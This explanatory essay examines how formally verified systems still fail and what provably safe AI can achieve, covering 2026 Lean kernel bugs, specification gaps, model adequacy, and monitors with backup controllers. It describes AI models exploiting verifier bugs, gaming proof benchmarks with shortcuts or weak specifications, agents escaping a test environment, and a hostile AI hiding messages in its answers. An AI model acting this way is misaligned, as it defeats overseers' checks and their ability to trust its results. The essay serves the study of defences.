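Some of the people most worried about AI do not ask for a proof of safety, and Yudkowsky is now one of them. He and Nate Soares wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that building superintelligent AI with present methods would lead to human extinction. The book's website answers no to the question *Are you saying we need provably safe AI?* According to the site, a literal proof that a superintelligence will be good is probably impossible even in principle, because any proof about its behaviour in the real world could rest on a mistaken view of how the world works.

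This is close to what Goertzel wrote in 2010 when criticizing Yudkowsky's colleagues, but it leads to the opposite conclusion about whether to continue. Goertzel thought that developers should proceed carefully without a proof and learn from early systems. In the book, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that society may reasonably take justified risks, but that superintelligence is not one of them. In their view, developers grow AI systems whose drives are only loosely related to what their makers intended, so disaster is the expected result, not a small remaining possibility. Showing that provable safety is an unreachable standard therefore does not answer their argument. A critic would have to show that present methods give developers much better control over an AI's drives than Yudkowsky and Soares believe.

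## How can a system fail when its safety proof is correct?

A mistaken view of how the world works is only one of the things that can leave a system unsafe after a verifier has accepted its safety proof. Kang and Kim name four conditions. The proof guarantees that the deployed system is safe only if all of them hold:

- The verifier is sound, meaning that it accepts only valid proofs.
- The theory, meaning the axioms and rules behind the proof, is consistent.
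- The definitions in the theorem, including the safety specification, express what people meant.
- The model is adequate, so the deployed system can do nothing that the model rules out.

The proof establishes none of these. The first two are mathematical claims with the same logical form as safety, so tests cannot establish them. The other two compare a piece of mathematics with an intention or a machine, and people have to make that comparison by other means.

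### Verifiers that accepted false theorems

In ordinary logic, any statement follows from a contradiction, so someone who gets a verifier to accept one contradiction can then prove anything. In Lean, the usual target is a proof of "False", a statement that should have no proof. With that proof, they can prove in one more short step that a program meets its specification, whatever the program does.

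According to *Lean4Lean* (2024), nobody reported a soundness bug in the kernel of any release of Lean 3, the previous version. In the summer of 2026, people found several in Lean 4, many with the help of AI models. Patrick Hulin found one with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and the developers fixed it on 22 July, according to Lean's release notes (2026). To exploit it, an attacker had to run a malicious program in the same process as the kernel. The bug did not affect comparator, the tool Lean's developers recommend for checking proofs from people who may be dishonest.

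The next bug did affect comparator. On 25 July Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. The conjecture states that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, and triple it and add one when it is odd. Lean accepted the disproof. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of False, and the developers had a fix within an hour of the report.

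The bug was in how the kernel handled data types nested inside other data types. To check such a definition, the kernel builds an auxiliary type. If the contents of the original type didn't use one of its parameters, the auxiliary type omitted that parameter, and the kernel never checked the expression the user had supplied for it. An ill-formed expression there led to the contradiction.

Kumar's file also passed nanoda, an independent checker that Chris Bailey wrote in a different programming language. Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, explained why in a postmortem, which skybrian quotes at length in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. Nanoda did inspect the expression that the official kernel neglected, but a week-old version of nanoda had an unrelated bug that made it wrongly accept that expression. To fool both programs, a forger therefore needed a separate bug in each.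 De Moura concluded that independent checking still works if users keep both programs up to date. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the official kernel because its developers had copied that part of the design, which shows that a second checker adds little where it is derived from the first.

In September the developers closed three more routes to a proof of False, all reported by Daniel Selsam of OpenAI, who had used the company's internal models. The release notes from Lean describe them:

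- The kernel stored pairs of expressions that it had found equal and chained them together, so its answer to one question could depend on which questions came before. An OpenAI agent built two different exploits from this. Nanoda rejected both.
- The kernel skipped a safeguard when it could not work out what sort of thing an expression was. Nanoda accepted the resulting false proof too, but the developers believe that lean4lean would not have.
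- A counter in the software that runs the kernel could overflow on a machine with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory. Kernels that did not use this software were unaffected.

The checker Nanoda would have stopped two of the three attacks, and requiring several unrelated checkers to agree would probably have stopped all three. Lean now hosts a site where anyone can submit a kernel, because disagreements between kernels expose bugs that would not show up in either alone. Two other defences are to keep the kernel small enough for people to inspect and to prove the checker itself correct, which is the aim of *Lean4Lean*. That proof must also be checked, so it reduces the need for trust but does not remove it.

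Bugs outside the kernel can mislead users in the same way. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows Lean's usual marks of approval beside a nonsensical proof of the theorem. The bug was in a function that extracts part of a text string. Lean is not unusual, since Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* cites past soundness bugs in Isabelle and many other proof assistants.

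How much these bugs matter depends on who wrote the proof. The September exploits all require a deliberately constructed input, which a mathematician is unlikely to produce by accident. But Tegmark and Omohundro want people to accept proofs from an AI that may be hostile, and such an AI would have a strong reason to look for exploits. De Moura expects more exploits. Brossard (2026), in *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug*, quotes him as saying that AIs are "really good at exploiting soundness bugs". Brossard adds that if a manufacturer had used Lean to certify aircraft software, for example, the proofs would need rechecking with a repaired kernel before anyone could rely on them again. But rechecking takes little effort, and defenders also use the same AI models to find bugs.

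### Inconsistent theories and false hypotheses

A sound verifier shows only that a theorem follows in a certain theory. If the theory is inconsistent, every statement can be proved in it, including that an unsafe program is safe. Such inconsistency is rare, but in 1902 Bertrand Russell pointed out a contradiction in the axioms on which Gottlob Frege had tried to base arithmetic.

If a theory includes basic arithmetic and is consistent, any program it proves safe is safe, even if some of the theory's claims about infinite sets are false. Suppose such a theory proved an unsafe program safe. On some input, the program would break its specification after finitely many steps. Basic arithmetic is enough to verify that run step by step, so the theory would also prove that the program breaks its specification. These two theorems contradict each other, so the theory would be inconsistent.

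A consistent theory of this kind cannot prove its own consistency, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. A stronger theory may prove it, but then the stronger theory's consistency is in question. For example, Mario Carneiro showed in 2019 that Lean's theory is consistent if the usual axioms of set theory are consistent with the existence of certain very large infinite sets. Confidence is reasonable because every proof in the theory depends on this one assumption, and mathematicians have looked for contradictions in set theory for about a century. Relying on a separate untested claim about each new program would be much riskier.

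Researchers also prove theorems from hypotheses that nobody has established, and in October 2026 one of the best known, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, turned out to be false. Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi put it forward in 1999. It held that no method of solving the 3-SAT problem avoids exponential growth in running time. The problem asks whether one can set *n* true-or-false variables so that every condition in a list holds, where each condition requires at least one of three variables to have a stated value. Trying every setting takes up to 2ⁿ attempts. *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* (2026) states the hypothesis as the claim that there is a constant *c* > 0 such that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in time 2ᶜⁿ, even with an extra factor that grows only polynomially with the length of the list.

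Researchers used the hypothesis to argue that other problems were hard. A researcher would show how to turn any 3-SAT problem into, say, a scheduling problem of about the same size. A fast scheduling algorithm would then solve 3-SAT quickly, which the hypothesis ruled out. The result was a theorem of the form "if the hypothesis is true, this problem is hard". GeekWeek's *Sztuczna inteligencja obaliła słynną hipotezę. Matematycy łapią się za głowy* reports Anthropic's estimate that more than 800 papers relied on the hypothesis.

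On 26 October OpenAI published an algorithm that is faster than the exponential time hypothesis allowed, and Anthropic announced its own a few hours later. Lance Fortnow discussed the result in "The Exponential Time Refutation", a 2026 post on his and Gasarch's blog, *Computational Complexity*. OpenAI's paper came with a Lean proof, which according to Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* covers a slightly weaker time bound than the paper but still refutes the hypothesis.

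The 800 papers contain no new errors. "If the hypothesis is true, scheduling is hard" is still a theorem, and the method of turning one problem into the other still works. But the theorem no longer gives any reason to believe that scheduling is hard, because its condition is false. If someone had added the hypothesis to set theory as an axiom, the combined theory would be inconsistent, and one could use it to prove both that scheduling is hard and that it is easy. Stating the hypothesis as a condition avoids this and lets readers see which results have lost their support.

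A claim that loses its support may still be true. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) describes some of the consequences. Several problems that had seemed to need exponential time can now be solved faster, such as finding the smallest set of points in a network that touches every link. For other problems, most of which require the chosen points to be connected, no such algorithm is known, and these may be as hard as researchers thought. *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* derives running-time bounds from a different assumption, and *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (2026) proposes relying instead on a 1990 hypothesis that remains plausible. Proofs that need no hypothesis would be better, but *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* (2026) describes them as far beyond current techniques for general computers.

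This explains why researchers reacted so differently. Daniel Lokshtanov said that about 50 of his papers might become irrelevant or need another look, according to NDTV's *AI May Have Disproved A 27-Year-Old Computer Science Theory*. In The News' *AI models challenge one of Computer Science's biggest assumptions*, Paturi said that research built around the hypothesis would not disappear. Both are right, because the reductions between problems remain valid even if the conclusions drawn from them do not.

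Someone relying on a conditional guarantee needs its conclusion to be true. The security of Rabin's encryption system also depends on an assumption, that factoring is difficult. A fast factoring method would leave Rabin's theorem correct but make the messages readable. The new 3-SAT algorithms pose no such practical threat. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) calculates that algorithms of this type gain nothing on general 3-SAT problems with fewer than about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables. But the hypothesis never offered practical protection either, because it described only how running times grow as the number of variables increases without limit. It implied nothing about a problem with 1,000 variables, so citing it as evidence that an attacker could not solve one would have been wrong even before October.

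### Specifications that miss what people meant

A theorem can follow from true assumptions in a consistent theory and still be about the wrong property. Suppose a programmer wants a program to sort a list of numbers and specifies only that the output must be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification. The programmer also has to require that the output contain the same numbers as the input, each the same number of times.

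Such gaps occur in serious projects too. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three programs that keep copies of the same data on several servers. Each had a machine-checked proof. The researchers found 16 bugs by reading the code and documentation, writing test cases, and disturbing the network and the file system.

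| Where the bug was | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code connecting the verified program to the network and disk | 11 | A crash at the wrong moment destroys saved data |
| Specification | 2 | The proof still succeeds if the server may carry out a request twice |
| Tools that run the verifier | 3 | The tool reports an incorrect program as verified |
| Verified protocols | 0 | |

One of the two specification bugs was in IronFleet. Networks sometimes deliver a message twice, so a server needs to detect duplicates. Otherwise a single request to add one to a counter may add two. IronFleet's server did detect them, but its specification did not require it to. Fonseca and colleagues disabled duplicate detection by changing seven lines, and the verifier still accepted the program.

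IronFleet's developers replied that they had known about the omission. They had set out to prove "linearizability", which roughly means that several servers behave like one server handling requests in turn, and they said their understanding of the term did not include protection against duplicates. Both sides agreed about what the verifier had checked but disagreed about what users would take "linearizability" to mean, which no proof could have settled.

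The other specification bug was a simple mistake in an example program for Chapar. The program was supposed to check that a photo existed whenever a post about it did. Instead, it checked that the post existed, in code that ran only if the post existed. This check could never fail, so proving that it never failed showed nothing about the photo.

The seven-line change to IronFleet suggests a general way to look for weak specifications, which is to damage the program on purpose and see whether the verifier rejects it. Fonseca and colleagues automated this by disabling statements and altering conditions. If the verifier still accepts the damaged program, either the disabled code was unnecessary or the specification has a gap, and a person has to decide which. The method can expose requirements that the programmers implemented and forgot to specify, but not ones that nobody thought of. Research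 on the subject continues with *DafnyCert* (2026), which deals with certifying the strength of specifications written in Dafny.

### Machines that do more than the model allows

Most of the bugs in the study came from wrong assumptions about the machines around the verified code. Chapar's algorithm needs a network that delivers every message exactly once, but its servers used a protocol that may lose or duplicate messages. A duplicated message could overwrite newer data with older data. Verdi's connecting code truncated the old snapshot of the data before the new one was safely on disk, so a crash between the two steps would lose both snapshots.

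One of Verdi's crashes even occurred inside code that Coq had generated from the verified program. A function that listed missing entries called itself once for each entry. When a server fell more than 500,000 requests behind and tried to catch up, the function ran out of memory and the program crashed. The proof did not cover this case because it did not account for memory limits.

Despite these failures, the study by Fonseca and colleagues suggests that proof removes errors from the part of a system it covers and leaves them where that part meets the rest. The researchers searched for more than eight months and looked specifically for errors in the protocols, which programmers find notoriously hard to get right. They found none, whereas mature systems without proofs have many. Nine of the eleven bugs in the connecting code made servers crash or hang, which the proofs for Verdi and Chapar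 were never meant to rule out. The study covers only three research prototypes, and because the researchers concentrated on source code, they may have missed faults elsewhere, such as in the operating system.

Engineers can at least write down where those edges are. The developers of seL4, a small operating-system kernel with one of the best-known software proofs, publish such a list. According to seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*, the main assumptions are:

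- The hand-written assembly code, about 340 lines on ARM processors, is correct.
- The code that starts the kernel, about 1,200 lines, leaves it in a proper initial state.
- The hardware works as the formal model predicts, and nobody has tampered with it.
- The kernel manages the processor's caches and address-translation hardware correctly.
- No other device with direct access to memory overwrites the kernel.
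- For the proof that secrets do not leak, the model includes every channel through which information could travel.

The developers know that the last assumption is false. A program can sometimes infer a secret from how long an operation takes, and the model leaves out timing. The secrecy theorem therefore covers only the channels in the model. Other assumptions have become unnecessary. On some processors, for example, users no longer have to trust the compiler, which translates source code into machine instructions, because an automatic tool proves that the compiler's output matches the source.

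The seL4 team lists the consistency of logic and the correctness of its proof checker separately, and advises anyone with doubts to worry first about the physical and low-level assumptions. That advice makes sense for a team that writes its own proofs, but after the events of 2026, people who accept proofs from an unknown AI should also worry about the checker.

The hardware assumption covers effects that few programmers would think to model. The seL4 page mentions cosmic rays, which can change a value in memory at random. An attacker can cause similar changes deliberately through an effect called Rowhammer. A program reads the same rows of a memory chip rapidly and repeatedly, and the electrical disturbance flips bits in neighbouring rows that the program has no permission to change. In the usual mathematical model, memory changes only when something writes to it. A proof that one program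 cannot alter another program's data is correct in that model, but on a vulnerable chip the data can change anyway.

The OpenAI test environment from which AI agents escaped in July 2026 also failed this fourth condition, because the deployed environment could do something that was not in the model its engineers had tested. Kang and Kim point out that the work of meeting the other three conditions can be shared, since one well-studied theory, one verifier and one library of definitions may serve thousands of proofs. But somebody has to compare the model with the machine again for every system, and an attacker can keep looking for differences as long as the system runs.

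### When AI writes the proofs

AI is quickly making software proofs easier to produce. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, measured this progress as of September 2025. They use "vericoding" to mean giving an AI a formal specification and having it write both a program and a proof that the program meets the specification. They collected 12,504 specifications in three languages and tested ordinary language models without special training. After each failure, the model received the verifier's error messages and could try again, usually up to five attempts in all.

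| Language | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Dafny | 82% |
| Verus, for programs in Rust | 44% |
| Lean | 27% |

In Dafny and Verus, an automatic solver fills in many of the proof steps, while in Lean the model has to supply more of them. The three rates are not strictly comparable, because well over half of the usable Lean tasks have no counterpart in the other languages. On an easier kind of Dafny task, where the program is already written and only the proof is missing, the best success rate had risen from 68 to 96 percent in a year.

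Most of these tasks involve a single function, and the figures are now old. They predate the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis by fourteen months. Researchers now also use harder tests. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) uses the vericoding tasks alongside a benchmark in which the AI must complete and repair proofs in an existing software project.

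Weak specifications become more dangerous when proofs are easy to produce. Bursuc and colleagues used AI to translate many specifications between languages and inspected a random sample by hand. A handful had trivial solutions, like the empty list in the sorting example. In some cases the translation had lost a requirement, and in others the human author had left it out. The researchers also had to screen the answers for known tricks before running the verifier, such as Lean's "sorry" command, which makes Lean accept a statement without a proof.

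The risk grows if the AI also writes the specification. *VerifyThisBench* (2025), for example, requires a model to produce the program, specification and proof together. The easiest way to succeed at such a task is to specify very little, so a separate person or program has to judge, without a proof, whether the specification matches the original request.

### Proofs about neural networks

The programs in these benchmarks are ordinary code. Researchers can also prove properties of a neural network directly, because a trained network is a fixed mathematical function. Many networks consist of weighted sums and a function called ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. A typical theorem states that every input within certain limits produces an output within certain limits.

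A tiny network has one input *x* and outputs ReLU(*x*) − ReLU(*x* − 1). The specification is that the output never exceeds 1.5 when *x* is between 0 and 2. One method passes the whole range of inputs through the network at once. The first term lies between 0 and 2 and the second between 0 and 1, so their difference lies between −1 and 2. This is a correct over-approximation, but it is too loose to prove the specification because it allows the first term to be 2 while the second is 0, which no value of *x* can produce.

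The verifier can do better by dividing the problem into cases. If *x* is at most 1, the second term is zero and the output is *x*, which is at most 1. If *x* is greater than 1, the output is *x* − (*x* − 1), which is 1. The output never exceeds 1, so the specification holds.

Each ReLU can double the number of cases, so a network with 300 of them could have up to 2³⁰⁰, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Practical tools combine loose bounds with a limited number of cases. They work well for small networks that control a device, where engineers can state the limits in physical units. For image classifiers, the usual theorem is that altering the pixels of one particular picture by less than a given amount won't change the network's answer. This guarantees protection against certain attacks, but it doesn't establish that the original answer was right, and it applies only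 to that picture and slightly altered versions of it.

Large language models are far bigger, and nobody has a formal specification of harmful advice for a proof to use. Engineers can avoid both problems by proving properties of the ordinary code around a network, such as the cut-off in the water tank.

### The work that remains

As proofs take less time, the specification and the model become a larger share of the work. Suppose, with invented figures, that a project needs 80 days for the proof and 20 for the specification and the model. If AI cuts the proof to 8 days, the project takes 28 days, and the specification and the model take up 71 percent of that time, up from 20 percent.

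AI can help with those 20 days too, but it gets less feedback. An AI that writes a faulty proof receives an error message and can try again thousands of times without human help. No program returns an error message when a specification omits something people care about, or when the formal model assumes that a network never duplicates messages but the real network can. A person may notice such a mistake by reading the specification, or an engineer may find it by testing the real machine.

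Fonseca and colleagues built a set of tests that target the assumptions around the verified code rather than the code itself, for instance by duplicating messages, reordering them and interrupting disk writes. The tests detect 13 of the 16 bugs, but this somewhat overstates their effectiveness, because the researchers built them after finding the bugs. The code that connects the verified parts to the rest of the machine is typically only a few hundred lines long, so testers can concentrate on it.

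## Can a proof tell us anything about the physical world?

A software proof describes only a model of a machine, so engineers have to test the real machine. In the 1980s philosophers and computer scientists argued about how much the difference between the model and the machine matters. Critics and supporters of provably safe AI are now having a similar argument about much larger systems.

### A model without a moon

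On 5 October 1960 the American early-warning station at Thule, Greenland, signalled a large Soviet missile attack. The people who met to assess the threat doubted it, partly because the system was new and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York. The moon had risen and was reflecting the station's radar signals, which the designers had not foreseen.

In *The Limits of Correctness*, Brian Cantwell Smith (1985) thought that a proof could not have prevented the false alarm set off by the moon. Designers write both the program and its specification in terms of a model, and this model did not include the moon. Even with a valid proof that the program announces an attack exactly when the model contains one, the alarm would still have sounded. Smith argued that a "proof of correctness" shows only that two formal descriptions are compatible, and that computer scientists should call this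 "relative consistency".

Simulations don't close the gap, because they run inside a model too. A simulated Greenland would also have had no moon.

Adding detail to the specification helps only up to a point. Smith imagines a contract that requires a refrigerator to keep its interior between 3 and 6 degrees. The refrigerator would fail to meet this specification if a customer unplugged it or put a running toaster inside, although nobody would blame the manufacturer. The contract would also have to describe proper use, which people normally leave to common sense.

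Part of Smith's case is out of date. In 1985 researchers could verify programs of up to several hundred lines, while the planned "Star Wars" missile defence needed an estimated ten million. Proofs are now far longer, and AI writes many of them. But his argument about models never depended on length. A longer proof would not have helped at Thule if its model still left out the moon.

### Fetzer's argument and the replies

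The philosopher James Fetzer (1988) argued in *Program Verification* that verification as a completely reliable guarantee of a program's performance "is not even a theoretical possibility". In his view, people can prove things about an algorithm because it is an abstract structure. But a program, as he used the word, makes a physical machine do something, and people can learn how physical things behave only from experience.

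Ardis, Basili and eight colleagues (1989) responded with a letter, *Editorial Process Verification*, in which they called the article "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous" and denied that their field promised absolute guarantees about hardware. Fetzer answered that a verification can be conclusive if it concerns abstract things, or can apply to a physical system if it relies on experience, but cannot do both. He also denied having called verification useless, and said he objected to people pursuing it in the belief that it could guarantee performance.

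The two sides agreed more about the logic than their language suggests. Nancy Leveson, one of the ten, wrote in a later column, quoted by the blogger egdaylight, that formal verification "can show only the consistency of two formal models", which is almost exactly what Smith had said.

They still disagreed about what the field had promised. Fetzer's main target was a sentence by the computer scientist Tony Hoare, which said that all the consequences of executing a program can in principle be deduced from its text. The logician Jon Barwise quoted the same sentence in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* (1989), and the mathematician Richard Dudley pointed out that Barwise had dropped Hoare's qualification, "in any given environment". Barwise replied that "environment" can mean either a computer's physical surroundings or a mathematical model of them. Hoare's claim is false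 on the first reading and true on the second, but then it is useful only to the extent that the model matches the physical surroundings.

Barwise regarded verification as a branch of applied mathematics, with the same limits as other branches. He thought the models of computers were unusually good, because engineers understand the machines they build. Three other researchers, whose letter he summarises, went further and argued that one can model a computer down to its logic gates, and that the remaining difference between a physical gate and its mathematical counterpart hardly matters.

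This reply works for the computer but not for everything around it. Barwise distinguished a correct program from a correct computer system, which also has to do its job among people and other machines. Proving that the system is correct requires a model of its users, including what they believe and want. Barwise wrote that modelling the solar system is "a piece of cake" by comparison.

*Program and Code* (2022) answers Fetzer by separating a program from the code stored in a machine. Punched tape or electrons in a memory cell represent the program, as ink on paper can represent a mathematical function. The theorem is then about the program, but whether a particular machine carries out the program that its memory represents remains an empirical question.

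Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, considers Fetzer's argument valid only against someone who would abandon testing. The developers of the verified seL4 kernel still test the code their proof assumes is correct, the kernel's speed, and whether its interface does what they intended. But tests don't make the proof unnecessary. Paulson compares a computer to a car that drives well but might explode if exactly 26 leaves blew underneath it, which no ordinary test drive would reveal.

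### What the argument establishes

The argument becomes clearer if one separates two statements:

- ***T*:** Every behaviour that the model allows is safe.
- ***A*:** This machine, in its actual surroundings, behaves only in ways that the model allows.

Together, *T* and *A* imply that the machine is safe. *T* is a theorem and remains true even if the machine fails, so *T* alone cannot imply that the machine works. *A* is a claim about the world, and people can support it only with evidence. They could derive it from a more detailed model, but then they would need evidence for that model.

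The one trivial exception, which Ladkin (2019) points out in *Fetzer*, is a specification that is true by logic alone, such as "the tank overflows or it does not". Every physical machine provably meets it, but only because it rules nothing out. More exactly, then, no theorem by itself implies that a physical machine will avoid something that could otherwise happen.

Fetzer's argument does not determine how strong the evidence for *A* can be. It applies equally to predictions of eclipses, which are extremely reliable although nobody can prove that the sun and moon will keep following the equations. The argument is therefore no reason to distrust a particular safety proof, whose reliability depends on how well its model fits the physical system.

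### Do the necessary models exist?

Supporters of provably safe AI generally accept that their theorems are about models of the world, but critics doubt that anyone can build good enough models for the dangers that matter most. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used tool for testing software, argues in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that using a world model only shifts the problem to showing that the model matches a reality that is partly unknown.

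Critics illustrate this with the lander that carried the Perseverance rover to Mars in 2021. Engineers used a verification tool to show that bugs in the onboard software would not make it fail. The proof did not cover the descent itself or a short circuit in the computer. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes about 20 percent of the risk to software. On those figures, eliminating every software bug would reduce the failure rate from 50 percent to about 40 percent.

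The critics add that physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of rules from which everything else can be derived. Omohundro replies that the Standard Model of particle physics, together with general relativity, covers everything in ordinary life. Physicists have tested the Standard Model up to energies of about 10¹¹ electronvolts, whereas a chemical bond involves fewer than 10. Even if he is right about the laws, nobody can use them to calculate how a human body will react to a new virus. Scientists instead use approximations at each level, which they choose based on measurements.

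Omohundro has a better argument, which is that a proof need not calculate the future in detail. He gives the example of a weight on a spring. If its mass is *m*, the stiffness of the spring is *k* and the distance from the resting point is *x*, the weight obeys

*m* d²*x*/d*t*² = −*kx*.

From this equation one can prove that the total energy, *E* = ½*mv*² + ½*kx*², where *v* is the speed, never changes. The first term cannot be negative, so ½*kx*² is at most *E*, and the weight can never be further than √(2*E*/*k*) from its resting point. As with the invariant for the water tank, this limit holds forever, and one can prove it without calculating where the weight will be at any particular time.

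The result assumes that the spring obeys the equation and that nobody pushes the weight. It also depends on finding a simple quantity that stays fixed. Critics think a brain or a large neural network is highly unlikely to have a similar quantity, and Omohundro grants that the behaviour of intelligent systems is hard to predict in detail. Instead, he wants to set limits on such systems and prove that they stay within them.

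### Models that allow too much

Even with the right equations, a prediction requires knowing the system's initial state. Critics note that in 2022 a leading simulation of a single, very simple cell covered 20 minutes of its life, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells. In 2024 scientists at Google mapped about one-millionth of a human brain, using 1.4 petabytes of data. Nobody could produce a safety proof that required the exact state of a person's body.

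With over-approximation, engineers don't need to know a system's exact state. Suppose they know only that a tank's level is between 40 and 60 units. The pump may run at any time and adds at most 5 units per step, and people draw unknown amounts. After three steps the level is at most 75, whatever the true level is and whoever used the water. The model is imprecise but sound because it allows for every possibility.

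The same method works for probabilities. The set of distributions for the sticking valve was also an over-approximation, because it included every failure rate consistent with the evidence.

Over-approximating weakens the conclusion. In this example, the highest level the model allows is 100 after eight steps and 105 after nine, so the proof covers only eight steps, even if the real pump hardly ever runs. A model that allows any behaviour is always sound but proves nothing. Hatfield-Dodds considers it laughable to claim that people can find over-approximations that are both sound and informative for the dangers in question.

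Supporters offer a virus as a counterexample. They argue that one can show a virus is harmless by comparing each of its proteins with each protein on the surface of human cells and showing that none of them can let the virus in, without predicting how often a patient will cough. This requires a model of a patch of cell membrane with a radius of only about 100 nanometres. The test would be overcautious and reject some useful gene therapies.

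The example shows how much a well-chosen boundary can simplify a problem, but the proposed test is not yet sound. Some viruses, such as herpes simplex, need several proteins acting together to enter a cell, and a test that compares one pair at a time could miss them. DNA can also do harm in other ways, for example by encoding a toxin or a virus that kills crops. Either the model has to include these possibilities or the theorem has to cover only infection of human cells. The supporters themselves say the full scheme is too hard for current capabilities.

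### When the surroundings include people

Hatfield-Dodds also argues that nobody can usefully verify the AI itself. Even a small language model has billions of parameters, far more than verification tools can handle. Treating the computer's rounded numbers as exact would simplify the task, but the conclusions might then not apply to the real system. Supporters largely agree, and would leave the network unverified and add a gatekeeper that lets through only those of its actions that come with a proof of safety, much like the cut-off in the tank.

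The gatekeeper needs a model of what each action would do. If the action is to send someone a message, the model has to cover how the reader might react. Supporters say their approach is meant for AI systems that may be able to exploit human psychology, and a critic asked how anyone could construct a sound over-approximation of human psychology. A model that allows every possible reaction to a message would allow disastrous ones, so the gatekeeper would have to block almost everything.

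One partial solution is to limit how much the AI can communicate. An AI that can choose among several correct answers could hide a message in its choice. If there are *k* acceptable answers and the AI may also decline to answer, its choice can carry up to log₂(*k* + 1) bits. With 1,023 acceptable answers, that is 10 bits. If the AI must also prove that its answer is the only correct one, it can only give that answer or decline, so its choice carries at most one bit.

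This works without a model of the reader, as long as the correct answer is safe to know. But most useful tasks, such as writing a letter or designing a building, have many acceptable answers. Supporters concede that specifying safety for a chatbot seems intractable. They recommend their approach for electricity grids, supply chains and research processes, where scientists understand the system well and individual decisions matter less.

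Hatfield-Dodds is frustrated that supporters talk about closed, well-understood domains when arguing that guarantees are feasible, but about the dangers of advanced AI in general when arguing that guarantees are important. His complaint is justified against anyone who presents proof as the only path to controllable AGI, but less so against the narrower aim of protecting infrastructure. A power grid that resists attack would limit the damage a hostile AI could do, even if no one could prove anything about the AI.

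### A monitor and a backup controller

Besides relying on the model, supporters propose to watch the system while it runs and to keep a simpler controller ready to take over. These safeguards can also make the proof easier.

Suppose the water tank stands outdoors and an AI that nobody understands controls the pump. The pump adds at most 5 units per step and rain adds at most 0.5. A simple backup controller can switch off the pump and open a drain that removes at least 2 units per step. While the backup is in control, the level of a full tank falls by at least 1.5 units per step, so a level that starts at 100 or below stays at 100 or below.

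The verifier now has to look only one step ahead. Whatever the AI does, the level can rise by at most 5.5 units in the next step:

- If the level is 94.5 or less, the AI may keep control, because the level will be at most 100 after the step and the backup could still take over.
- If the level is above 94.5, the backup takes over immediately.

Engineers call a state recoverable if the backup can keep the system safe from there. Every step of this scheme ends in a recoverable state, so by induction the tank never overflows. The guarantee has no time limit, even though the verifier never predicts the AI's behaviour more than one step ahead. Such designs are called black-box simplex architectures.

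The proof still assumes that rain adds at most 0.5 units per step, and a runtime monitor can check this. If the level rises from 80 to 83 while the pump is off and the drain is closed, the rise is larger than the model allows. The monitor can then hand control to the backup and alert an engineer. Supporters suggest the same for a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained in simulation. The simulator represents the soft rubber of the bat by three extra springs. Nobody has proved how accurate this is, but a monitor could detect when the ball behaves differently from the simulation.

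Smith described a simple version in 1985. A robot arm reaches for a wheel, and force sensors show whether the wheel is where the model placed it. He added that such feedback is useful only with adequate sensors and a chance to recover from minor mistakes.

Both conditions can fail. If the tank's sensor sticks at 50 while the pump is running, the monitor will not react, because the model allows people to draw exactly as much water as the pump adds. The more a model allows, the fewer faults will contradict it. Smith also describes an American false alarm that began when an operator mistakenly mounted a training tape of a simulated Soviet attack. A monitor that compared the data with the model would probably have found nothing wrong, since the system was built to recognise such attacks.

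The backup also depends on assumptions. A drain that removes 2 units per step cannot keep up with a cloudburst that adds 3, even if the monitor detects the cloudburst at once. No backup controller can recall a virus after its release or make someone forget a message.

Hatfield-Dodds thinks monitors are an excellent idea but would be pointless if people really believed they had a guarantee. This is true if the guarantee is unconditional, but a conditional guarantee is a good reason to install a monitor, because people need to know when the guarantee's conditions no longer hold.

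### How small errors add up

A proof about physical equipment can rarely rule out all failure. In 2024 a container ship lost power and brought down the Francis Scott Key Bridge in Baltimore, killing six people. Omohundro cites this as the kind of disaster that better engineering could prevent. A sceptic replied that a proof based on the ship's circuit diagram would be trivial, because power sources in circuit diagrams never fail, while one based on the physics of every part would be impossible. Omohundro answered that engineers should prove limits on the probability of failure and on the damage it can cause.

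Elementary probability gives a bound of this kind. Suppose a verifier has proved that a property holds for *n* steps in the model. Suppose also that, in each step, the probability that reality departs from the model is at most *e*, whatever has happened before. The probabilities multiply, as they did for the tank's sticking valve, so reality matches the model for all *n* steps with probability at least (1 − *e*)ⁿ. The property therefore holds in reality with at least this probability.

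| Error per step, *e* | 100 steps | 10,000 steps | 1,000,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.99 | 0.37 | almost 0 |
| 0.000001 | 0.9999 | 0.99 | 0.37 |
| 0.00000001 | 0.999999 | 0.9999 | 0.99 |

If each step lasts a second, 10,000 steps take less than three hours. *e* would have to be about 3 in 10 billion to guarantee the property for a year with probability 0.99. The true probability of safety may be much higher than the bound, because many departures from the model do no harm.

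Shorter proofs do not solve this problem by themselves. With an error of 0.0001 per step, a proof for 100 steps gives a bound of 0.99, but over a hundred such periods in a row, or 10,000 steps, the bound falls back to 0.37. If a monitor and a backup together deal safely with at least 99 of every 100 departures, at most one step in a million contains a departure that can cause harm, and the bound for 10,000 steps rises to 0.99.

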